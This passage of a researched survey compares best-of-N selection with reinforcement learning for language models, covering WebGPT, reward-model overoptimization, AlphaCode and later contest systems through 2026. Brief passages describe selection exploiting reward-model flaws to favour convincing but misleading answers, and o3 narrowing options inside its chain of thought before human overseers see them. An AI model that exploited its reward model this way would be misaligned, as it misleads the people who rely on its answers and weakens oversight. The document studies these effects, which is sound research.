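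Selection and reinforcement learning performed more similarly in the summarization project. An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that human judges rated them about equally at any given reward-model score, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the imitator to reach that score. It also moved further in WebGPT, where the researchers stopped it at a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the imitator, compared with at most 3.2 for best-of-64. In WebGPT, selection therefore produced better answers while staying closer to human behaviour.

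That advantage may not hold when developers optimize harder. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that even best-of-4 significantly improved WebGPT, but that best-of-N suits only small amounts of optimization. In summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-N would need around 60,000 samples to reach that level.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the methods more systematically. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

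best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The α term is the initial benefit of optimizing, and the β term is the growing cost of exploiting the smaller model's errors. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

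Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, but it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N. A developer who can train and tune the model may therefore get more from reinforcement learning, even with the same reward model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) also used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against an OpenAI model from 44% to 55% on everyday instructions.

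The two methods also use computation at different stages. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer by reinforcement learning, but each summary afterwards took only one sample. WebGPT skipped that training but ran 64 browsing sessions for every question. In a service with millions of users, those sessions would soon use more computation than the training. Nakano and colleagues saw a use for reinforcement learning when computation per answer is limited.

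### How much the 56% shows

A win rate of 56% against the demonstrators clears only the lowest of the three bars for being better than human. Each comparison matched a WebGPT answer against one that a single contractor wrote in about 15 minutes. These comparisons didn't test WebGPT against the best contractor, let alone a specialist in the subject. The group it imitated was also small, since five contractors supplied about half of the project's data.

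The judges also followed the same procedure as the contractors whose comparisons had trained the reward model, giving most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported claims. The demonstrators had similar instructions, which makes the evaluation fairer, but only WebGPT could choose from 64 answers using a model of such judges' preferences.

The comparison with Reddit largely avoids this problem because the researchers hired new contractors for it, gave them minimal instructions and removed WebGPT's citations. But the human answers in this comparison were weaker, since many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers.

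Expert judges might not have reversed the result. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts preferred GPT-3's answers to human ones 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and in law, but in history they preferred the human answers 75.6% of the time. These experts only judged answers, so the study didn't test how a model would fare against expert-written ones.

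OpenAI described WebGPT and its demonstrators as about equally accurate on questions like those in the training data, so WebGPT's advantage over them was not mainly one of accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT drew on an unreliable website and answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

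Selection can make this kind of error more likely. A reward model trained on judgements of whether quotes support a claim will give convincing quotes high scores, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in answers that accepted a question's false assumptions, and expected it to get worse with more capable models. Human-like proposals can still mislead, because people also cherry-pick sources.

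### Selecting by predicted preference since WebGPT

Later research has mostly confirmed that the selector is the weak point. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, their smaller reward model usually scored a human summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. Such quirks in the selector help explain why Huang and colleagues found that a very large N can make results worse.

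According to the review of earlier work in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes scoring candidates more pessimistically without changing the reward model. Better reward models help more directly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on its test and the quality of the answers they pick in best-of-N sampling.

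A reward model that is good for selecting answers isn't necessarily good for training, though. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and is slow if a correct ranking comes with nearly equal scores.

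How far selection can go also depends on how many human comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning behind the first term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can do no more than identify the best of 2M, and under a bell curve the best of many draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. In this simplest form of the law, ten times WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons would raise the limit by about 11%.

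Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model instead of human judges, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, compared with 80% for the square root of M. The same law held for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. So with a fixed set of comparisons, switching from best-of-N to reinforcement learning wouldn't overcome this limit. But the theory assumes comparisons chosen in advance, and both OpenAI projects kept collecting new ones on the output of their improved models.

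Researchers have also combined the two methods. Nakano and colleagues had suggested training a model to improve the best of its samples rather than its average sample. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this for programming tasks, where ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the quality of best-of-N at large N. Many developers now train models on selected outputs, much as the reply to Jermyn's post suggested, and *BrowserAgent* (2025) applies this to models that operate a web browser, as WebGPT did.

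## AlphaCode and the million samples per problem

WebGPT chose among 64 answers with a reward model that could give a convincing but wrong answer a high score. A short program is much easier to judge, because a computer can run it. DeepMind took advantage of this in AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that generated up to a million candidate programs per problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reports how the system's success changed between a thousand candidates and a million, which helps quantify how much the computation required limits selection.

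In a typical contest, entrants have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem comes with a description and at least one example test, which pairs an input with the correct output. Entrants send their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests and reports whether they passed. Wrong submissions bring a penalty.

### From a million programs to ten submissions

Li and colleagues first trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. They then trained it further on about 13,000 contest problems and the programs people had submitted for them, many from Codeforces, which holds weekly contests. A large share of those submissions were wrong, so the researchers labelled each one as correct or incorrect and always asked the finished model for a correct one. The largest version had 41 billion parameters. The computer scientist J. Zico Kolter, quoted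 by GeekWire, found it surprising that AlphaCode had no built-in knowledge of how programs are structured and learned this only from existing code.

A million near-copies of one program would be useless, so the researchers varied the samples. They requested half in Python and half in C++, and added random hints about the problem's difficulty and the kind of method to use. On one problem about prime numbers, the model found 29 correct programs with the hint "number theory" and only 9 with "brute force". Yet drawing new random hints for every sample worked at least as well as supplying the true ones, apparently because varied hints helped as much as accurate ones.

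The system first ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99% of them. That could still leave thousands, many of them the same solution written in different ways. A second model generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them, which it could do without knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. This works much like a vote, because correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

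### One problem from start to finish

"Backspace" is a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty. The solver gets two strings of letters, s and t, and must determine whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. Each press skips one letter of s and deletes the last typed letter that remains, if there is one.

One of AlphaCode's programs solves this by working backwards. If the last letters of s and t match, it crosses both off. If they differ, the last letter of s has to become a backspace, which also removes the letter before it, so the program drops two letters from s. When it has matched all of t, the answer is yes, because any letters left at the start of s can become backspaces with nothing to delete. If s runs out first, the answer is no. For example, if s is "ababa" and t is "bb", the program drops two letters to leave "aba", drops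 two more to leave "a", and then runs out of letters, so the answer is no.

The example test for this problem contains four cases. A program that only checks whether s ends with t would get all four right, but it is wrong in general. If s is "axya", pressing backspace instead of "y" produces "aa", even though "axya" doesn't end in "aa". Filtering would keep both this shortcut and the correct program. An invented input like "axya" would put them in separate groups but wouldn't show which group was right. With ten submissions, the system can submit a program from each group for the contest server to test.

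The example tests matter even more than the server. Li and colleagues found that without them, drawing more samples hardly improved the solve rate. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, estimated that AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas most human programmers would manage without examples with a little more work.

### About as good as the median contestant

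Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle, and its results in single contests ranged from the top 21% to the top 74%. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of the people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They suspect this figure looks better than the average rank because stronger contestants compete more often.

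AlphaCode averaged 2.4 submissions per solved problem. When the researchers lifted the limit of ten submissions, its average rank rose to the top 48.8%, but it used 28.8 submissions per solved problem. The hardest problem it solved, rated 1800, took 92 submissions. A correct program was already among the candidates for that problem, but the example tests and grouping did not find it quickly.

The comparison with human contestants is not quite even. The researchers submitted the programs after the contests had ended and calculated where AlphaCode would have placed. On problems with several valid answers, they changed the example output to the answer that most human solutions gave, which affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved. They also assumed that AlphaCode had 7,500 of Google's AI chips running for the whole contest.

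Selection nevertheless improved the system greatly. Fewer than one sample in a hundred passed even the example tests, so a system that submitted one unselected sample per problem would have lost to almost anyone who solved a problem. Choosing among up to a million samples per problem raised AlphaCode to roughly the level of the median contestant, who is a better programmer than most, since few people enter these contests.

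### What each tenfold increase in samples added

Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode on 117 problems published after its training data. The table shows the share it solved with ten submissions, by the number of samples per problem.

| Model | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
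| 41 billion, with grouping | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The solve rate rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in samples, a pattern called log-linear scaling. For the best system, the three tenfold increases added 5.2, 5.6 and 2.4 percentage points, an average of 4.4. Solving half the problems would take about 4 billion samples per problem at the average rate, or about 4 trillion at the rate of the last increase. Li and colleagues warn that "the costs quickly become prohibitive".

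Part of the slowdown at the end comes from selection, because the curve flattens less when the system may submit every sample (the pass@k measure). With a million samples, the largest model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests on 92% of the problems, but the full system solved only 34%. On some of the unsolved problems, none of the samples was correct, and on the rest the system generated a correct program but didn't submit it. Li and colleagues report a large gap between their selector and a perfect one, so AlphaCode clearly missed some problems because it couldn't pick out the correct program, even though it could run the candidates.

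Drawing more samples was also less efficient than other improvements. Grouping programs by behaviour let 100,000 samples match the result of a million without grouping. The early training on ordinary human code from GitHub helped far more, outweighing a hundredfold increase in samples. A model with about 1 billion parameters that had this training solved 12.4% of the problems with a thousand samples, while one trained only on contest programs solved 10.5% with a hundred thousand. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, the GitHub training improved coverage.

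The solve rates in the table are probably too high. The researchers took 50 problems that a smaller model had supposedly solved, examined one accepted program for each, and found that 46% were wrong or too slow to count. Most of these were too slow, and only 4% of the 50 programs gave wrong answers. The contest results don't have this problem because Codeforces applied its own tests and time limits.

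A more basic doubt concerns longer programs. AlphaCode's solutions were often about 20 lines long. Davis suggested that if every further 20 lines multiplied the number of samples needed by a million, a 200-line program, a standard assignment for second-year students, would need 10⁶⁰ samples, though only an experiment could confirm this. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports a similar worry from a colleague, but he was astonished by what individual programs could do. One had to recognize a system of equations in a story about touring singers and solve it by a shortcut instead of the standard method.

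The argument assumes that nothing checks the program until it is complete. Human programmers usually test a long program part by part, which saves attempts just as checking each step of a plan does. AlphaCode couldn't do this with its example tests, because they applied only to finished programs.

### AlphaCode 2 and the value of better proposals

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that kept the same overall method but mainly differed in its models. It replaced AlphaCode's models with versions of Gemini Pro, a much more capable general language model, trained further on about 30 million human programs. The system still drew up to a million samples, and filtering them on the example tests now removed about 95%. It then grouped the remaining programs, and a new scoring model chose the most promising one from each of the ten largest groups.

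AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants on average, while AlphaCode had done better than 46%. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million.

That last comparison best shows where the improvement came from. If 95% of 100 samples fail the example tests, about five remain, which is fewer than the ten submissions allowed. The system could usually submit all of them, so the new scoring model can't have made much difference here. Nearly all of the ten-thousandfold reduction in samples must have come from better proposals. A sample from Gemini Pro may well have taken more compute than one from AlphaCode, but hardly ten thousand times more.

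Selection still added a good deal to AlphaCode 2's performance. Going from 100 samples to a million raised its solve rate from about 25% to 43%, or roughly 4.5 points for each tenfold increase. That was much the same pace as before, though the better model started from a higher level. Google DeepMind called the system too costly to operate at scale.

These results support Jermyn's preference for a better model over a very large N, and the better model still learned mainly from what people had written.

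Google DeepMind also let human programmers add their own conditions for filtering the samples, and the combination scored above the 90th percentile. This version is closest to the hospital scheme, because a person who understands the problem helps to choose. It shows that human judgement could still help, even with a million programs, example tests and a trained scoring model.

### Doubts about the contests and the training data

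A Codeforces user called Chilli tracked down the accounts AlphaCode 2 used and repeated most of the evaluation from their public submissions. The solve rate was again 43%, and Chilli estimated a rating of about 1650, some 400 points above AlphaCode.

Chilli was less happy with the choice of contests. Eleven of the twelve came from the easier of the two divisions that Google DeepMind used. The selection skipped some contests held in the same period, and the most recent was from June, although the tests took place in October and November. Halfway through one contest, the organizers announced that the results wouldn't count towards ratings, which probably led many people to stop trying. These problems make the 85th percentile a rough figure, though they don't show that Google DeepMind picked favourable contests.

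Speed also inflated AlphaCode 2's rating. In one contest its result was worth a rating of 2196, but people rated as low as 1640 solved the same problems more slowly. Apart from one very hard problem rated 3200, it solved only four rated above 1600. It also failed on a problem rated 1200 despite many attempts, and Chilli guessed that the problem's example tests were too uninformative for filtering to work.

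The problem rated 3200 raised a more serious suspicion, because AlphaCode 2's program closely resembled solutions already on the web. If the model had seen one in training, its success would show memory rather than skill. A developer replied that the team had searched the training data for the problem, its solutions and its tutorial, and found none of them. The developers also pointed out that the system solved nearly all the problems it had trained on, far more than the 43% it solved in the test. A series of live contests would have been much more convincing. Even if this solution leaked, not counting it would lower the solve rate by only about one percentage point.

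Leakage is less of a worry for the original AlphaCode, because Li and colleagues used only training data that was older than the test problems. They also tested submitting old solutions unchanged. This solved 4.1% of the test problems when training and test problems were split at random, but none when they were split by date.

Neither system came near the best humans. In May 2024 the highest rating on Codeforces was 3757, according to the leaderboard beside a post titled *Please help me solve this problem!*. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Taken literally, the gap of about 2,100 points between AlphaCode 2 and the top contestant means odds of well over 100,000 to one in the contestant's favor. Later systems have closed that gap. According to Google DeepMind (2025), one of them, a version of Gemini, would have come second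 among the university teams at a world final (see "Selection against reinforcement learning in programming contests, 2024 to 2026").

### How human-like the programs were

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) compared 44 correct AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human submissions for the same 22 problems. They split each program into overlapping runs of three symbols, such as a variable name, a plus sign and a number. They measured the similarity of two programs by dividing the number of runs they share by the number that appear in either, so identical programs score 1.

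On average, the human program closest to an AlphaCode program scored 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four AlphaCode programs were identical to a human one, all on the easiest problems, which have few sensible ways to write the answer. Only 3.3% of the runs in AlphaCode's C++ programs and 8.9% in its Python programs appeared in no human submission. AlphaCode's programs therefore consisted almost entirely of small pieces that people had also used on the same problem, usually in a combination that nobody in the sample had written.

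The study doesn't report how closely one person's program resembles the nearest program by someone else, so it can't show whether 0.56 is high or low. Runs of three symbols are so short that almost any working program would share many of them with a thousand others. The 44 programs came from DeepMind's website and were all correct, so they poorly represent the million samples behind each answer.

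Li and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text that each correct program shared with the training data, and found similar lengths for AlphaCode's programs and for people's. The shared text was mostly routine code for reading the input. AlphaCode also left about as much useless code in its programs as people do.

The programs differed more in quality. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues timed each AlphaCode program and the most similar human program on large inputs. The human program was significantly faster for 11 of the 22 C++ problems, while AlphaCode's was faster for 3, and only by tiny margins. On harder problems, AlphaCode tended to add unnecessary loops. An experienced programmer might avoid these, but a person could easily have written them, so the programs still count as human-like proposals.

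In the final stage of AlphaCode's training, Li and colleagues went beyond pure imitation and used GOLD, a form of offline reinforcement learning. It was offline because the model learned only from a fixed collection of human programs, not from the results of its own attempts. Ordinary imitation gives every word or symbol in those programs equal weight, while GOLD gives more weight to those to which the model already assigns a higher probability. In AlphaCode's version, the weight was the square root of that probability, with a minimum of 0.05. A symbol with probability 0.81 had a weight of 0.9, and one with probability 0.01 had a weight of 0.1.

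The researchers chose GOLD because a contest requires only one correct program, whereas ordinary imitation also trains the model to reproduce every unusual way of writing it. GOLD narrows the range of human behaviour the model reproduces, but adds nothing from outside that range. In tests with the 1-billion-parameter model, it raised the solve rate from 10.6% to 12.4% with a thousand samples and from 23.2% to 24.2% with a million, so a version trained by imitation alone would probably have placed only slightly lower.

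## Selection against reinforcement learning in programming contests, 2024 to 2026

AlphaCode and its successor learned mainly from programs that people had written, and got much of their strength from selection. OpenAI's later contest systems learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning. One of them, o1-ioi, also used an elaborate selection procedure in the style of AlphaCode. Its successor, o3, had more reinforcement learning and a very simple selection rule. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o3 and is the clearest direct test of how much each approach can achieve.

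Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In that chain, a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning makes the chains that lead to good answers more likely. Both models could also run code while working on a problem.

### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and an easier subtask might, for example, have only small inputs. Contestants have ten hours in total and can submit up to 50 programs per problem. Their best result on each subtask counts.

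The system sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. To compare them, the model wrote generators of random test inputs and checkers that tested whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. The system ran every program on 256 inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs.

It then ranked the groups. A learned scoring model rated each program, and programs lost points for failing the public example tests or the tests the model had written. A group's score was its members' average score, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI set these penalties by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads.

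Finally, the system cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best group each time. Solving an easy subtask also helped with the harder ones. A correct program for the full problem has to give the same outputs as the accepted program on small inputs, so the system could discard every candidate that didn't.

### Selection compared with further training

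OpenAI first tested its models on simulated Codeforces contests from the site's top division. Each system's percentile is the share of competitors it outperformed.

| System | Hand-designed selection | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | none | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | none | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | none | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi | public example tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi | full procedure | 2214 | 98 |
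| o3, early version | none | 2724 | 99.8 |

Selection raised o1-ioi's score by 407 points. The simplest step, rejecting programs that failed the public tests, added 285 points, and grouping and scoring added the other 122. The early version of o3 scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi with selection.

In the live olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, close to the median contestant. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit from 50 to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection procedure had therefore captured a little over a quarter of the possible gain over random submission from those programs. o1-ioi lost about 149 points by failing to pick out the best programs it had generated, and the remaining 238 because 10,000 attempts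 did not produce the solutions needed.

With the normal limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems. Even a perfect selector could not have reached that score by choosing from the 10,000 programs per problem that o1-ioi submitted, though it might have with more samples.

### The selection that remained in o3

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning "alone" can reach this level. That slightly overstates the result, because OpenAI selected o3's 50 submissions for each problem from a pool of 1,024 programs, choosing those on which the model had spent the most computation. It didn't report how 50 random programs would have done, so the value of this rule for o3 is unknown. When NVIDIA researchers later tried a similar rule on another model, choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277 points on the 2025 olympiad, compared with 300 for random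 choice.

Some of the selection had also moved inside the model. On problems where a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. Human contestants do the same. OpenAI's engineers had designed o1-ioi's checks by hand, whereas o3 developed this one during training.

This change matters if a human oversees the choice. With o1-ioi, a person could in principle inspect the candidates, the groups and the scoring rule. But o3 does much of its proposing and rejecting within a single chain of thought, so an overseer who sees only finished programs would be choosing from options the model had already narrowed down.

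OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning and then gave o1-ioi more of it on difficult programming problems. The results therefore compare a system that had moderate reinforcement learning and heavy selection with one that had more reinforcement learning and light selection, so they also can't show how imitation compares with reinforcement learning. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is closer to a test of reinforcement learning itself, and it added 865 rating points, about twice what selection added to o1-ioi.

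Even the narrower comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI ran o3 on the olympiad problems after the contest, using a later version than in the Codeforces test, with more recent training data. That data ended before the olympiad, and a search found no sign of the problems in it. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, but did not say how much computation either system used per program. The results therefore show that a better-trained model overtook an older one with an elaborate selector, but not which approach would do better with the same amount of computation.

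### GenCluster and the value of a better selector

Developers kept generating large pools of programs, which they would have stopped doing if training had made selection pointless. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes generating 500 candidate programs per problem for the 2025 olympiad and filtering them before submission, much as AlphaCode had done.

The NVIDIA group (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect more systematically in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download. Their selection method, GenCluster, groups programs by their outputs, as o1-ioi did, but ranks the groups by a tournament. In each match, the model compares one program from each of two groups and picks the one it judges better. Each group plays ten matches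 against random opponents, and GenCluster first submits programs from the groups with the most wins.

With 50 programs per subtask, GenCluster scored 332.27 on the 2025 olympiad. With 5,000, it scored 446.75, enough for a gold medal under the normal limit of 50 submissions. Each tenfold increase in samples added about 57 points on average. The higher score would have placed the system around 26th, behind the winning student's 591.23.

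The choice of selector mattered at least as much as the number of samples. Random choice from the same 5,000 programs per subtask scored 300.10. AlphaCode's method of starting with the largest groups did no better, scoring 299.87. Group size is a good guide only if correct programs are common enough to form large groups, and on olympiad problems they are usually rare. The tournament can favour a small group if the model judges its program to be better.

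Yet GenCluster still missed many of the good programs it had generated. Samadi and colleagues calculated the score it would have reached with unlimited submissions, and its actual score fell further behind that as the pool grew. The tournament's results stopped improving after about ten matches per group, perhaps because the model's judgement was the limit. Extra test inputs separated correct programs from incorrect ones more cleanly, but they also split the pool into more groups, and the same 50 submissions had to cover them.

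The run also took a lot of computation. Generating the programs used about 7.3 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and judging them used about as many. A hospital manager with 5,000 draft plans would need a similar number of tokens, but couldn't run the plans on 100 test inputs first.

### GenCorrect and feedback between rounds

GenCluster uses the contest's verdicts mainly to decide when to stop working on a subtask, while NVIDIA's next method, GenCorrect, uses them to write better programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes up to five rounds, each of which generates as many as 200 programs for a problem and submits ten.

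In each round, the system submits ten programs chosen to differ from one another. It repeatedly picks the program least similar to those already picked, groups each remaining program with the pick it most resembles, and submits the most promising program from each group. The contest server returns a score for every subtask. In the next round, the model receives the best scores so far and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already works and to help with what doesn't. Five rounds use all 50 submissions that the rules allow.

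Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, the larger of the two models tested, has 550 billion parameters. On the 2025 olympiad it averaged 304 points with one program per problem, 343.9 after one round of GenCorrect and 502.0 after five. It passed the gold-medal threshold of 438.3 after the third round.

The model would score 505 if it could submit all of 200 programs for each problem, so a typical first round produced programs worth about 500 points, but the ten submissions earned only 344. Four rounds of feedback recovered nearly all of the difference. This suggests that feedback mostly helped the model recognize good programs, but each round also generated new ones, so the effects of better recognition and better programs are hard to separate.

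Feedback also seems to work better when it is more detailed. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams compete, the server reports only whether a program solved the whole problem. On the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC finals, GenCorrect raised the same model's score from 9.0 to 9.6 solved problems and then stopped improving it. Ficek and colleagues think the verdicts gave the model too little to work with, but the few remaining problems may have been too hard.

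Smaller models can benefit as well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model scored 343.37 points on the 2025 olympiad, enough for a silver medal, with up to 50 rounds of feedback. A later model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) scored 439.28 with up to 2,000 attempts and 507.66 with up to 5,000. Both models received the verdicts on their earlier submissions, so their proposals did not come from a fixed distribution. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be a manager who tries several plans, reports which parts worked, and asks for new drafts.

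### The 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA ran a contest version of Ultra-CC during the August 2026 olympiad, before the problems became public. It had no internet access and the same limits on time and submissions (50) as the contestants, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. Xu Qiwen, a student from Nanjing, had the highest score of the nearly 400 human contestants with 498.27, a figure that Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives.

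For the last round, the team increased the number of programs from 200 to 1,000 per problem and ran them on generated tests to choose ten. To generate that many in time, it stored the model's parameters less precisely. This made generation 3.7 times as fast but lowered the model's single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The team accepted worse proposals to get more of them, which is the opposite of what Jermyn's cost argument supports. But it had only one attempt at the contest, and a high score mattered more to it than efficiency.

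The extra effort may not have been decisive. In five later runs on the same problems, the standard version of GenCorrect scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The live result was within that range, and at least one of those runs would have finished just below Xu.

Outscoring Xu is a much weaker achievement than outperforming every human programmer. The olympiad is for school students, and the winning score varies widely from year to year. On the 2025 problems, Ultra-CC scored 502 points, 89 fewer than the top student. The 2026 run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's high-end processors. Ficek and colleagues describe it as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

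### Other contests and the newest scores

A month earlier, an OpenAI system had a stronger result against human experts at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which bring together twelve of the world's best competitive programmers. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the system won both divisions and solved two algorithm problems that none of the finalists could. In the algorithm division, it earned all 8,300 points, while the runner-up earned 4,300.

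OpenAI has said little about how much selection was involved. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's Borys Minaiev describes a general model with a little surrounding software to increase the computation used during the contest. Two hours in, the system had made several failed attempts on the two hardest problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), contestants got a verdict on every submission and a five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt. A system that could generate and test solutions for hours had an advantage here over one that had to answer immediately.

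The leading AI entries at the 2025 ICPC finals also used both generation and selection. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, one more than the best university team. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI explained that two models generated programs and one of them chose which to submit. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the last problem took nine submissions. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, which would have placed it second. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran tests, and then revised their programs based on all the copies' attempts. The next ICPC finals are in April 2027.

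By November 2026, the best general models no longer needed a separate selector for olympiad problems. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) gives each model an ordinary programming workspace and grades the one program it leaves there. The model can write and run its own tests, but gets no verdicts from the official grader. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on 18 problems from three olympiads. These included the 2026 problems, which were not public when Google trained Argon.

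These models were also far cheaper to run than GenCluster. Argon used about 8 million tokens per attempt, and Astra used about 1 million, which cost $5 to $7. GenCluster used about 2.4 billion tokens per problem and scored lower. Token prices vary between models, but not enough to offset a difference of several hundredfold. As with o1-ioi and o3, newer models reached a higher level with much less external selection within about a year.

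### Why these results do not vindicate human-like proposals

Imitation and selection account for nearly all of the improvement in NVIDIA's smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, on the 2025 olympiad, which could be read as support for the hospital scheme. Training the model to imitate worked solutions raised its score from 130 points to 280. Reinforcement learning then added only 11 points, and GenCorrect brought the score to 468.

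But the model was imitating another AI rather than people. The 1.2 million worked solutions it was trained on came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reasoning model that scored 332 points by itself with one program per problem. Ficek and colleagues attribute the large gain from imitation to the strength of such teachers. Imitation can pass on strategies that a teacher learned from rewards, even if the student never receives a reward. In the terms used by Chen and colleagues, the student takes on the coverage of its training text, which an AI wrote in this case.

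The larger model, Ultra-CC, is no closer to a pure imitator of humans. It received no reinforcement learning for contests, but it started from a version of the model that had already learned from automatically checked rewards. NVIDIA then trained it on reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash or, for the 2026 olympiad, from GLM-5.2. GenCluster's gpt-oss-120b is also a reasoning model. All the candidates in these experiments therefore came from models trained with rewards, on another AI's reasoning, or both.

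The smaller model's reinforcement learning also included no penalty for moving away from its starting point, whereas WebGPT's researchers had limited that distance. In Nano-CC, only a program with full marks earned a reward, so nothing in this stage favoured reasoning that a person might have written.

The results support one part of the case for selection. Selection and feedback can lift an imitator past its teacher's ordinary performance, much as selection did for WebGPT. On the 2025 olympiad, each of NVIDIA's models did worse with one program per problem than the AI it had imitated. Ultra-CC, for example, scored 59.4%, while its teacher, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, Nano-CC scored 71.6% and Ultra-CC 74.5% with a single program, against 69.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GenCorrect, the version trained on the weaker DeepSeek model reached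 84% on the olympiad, well above a single attempt by either teacher. The teacher would presumably gain from the same treatment, so this isn't evidence that the imitator has become the better programmer.

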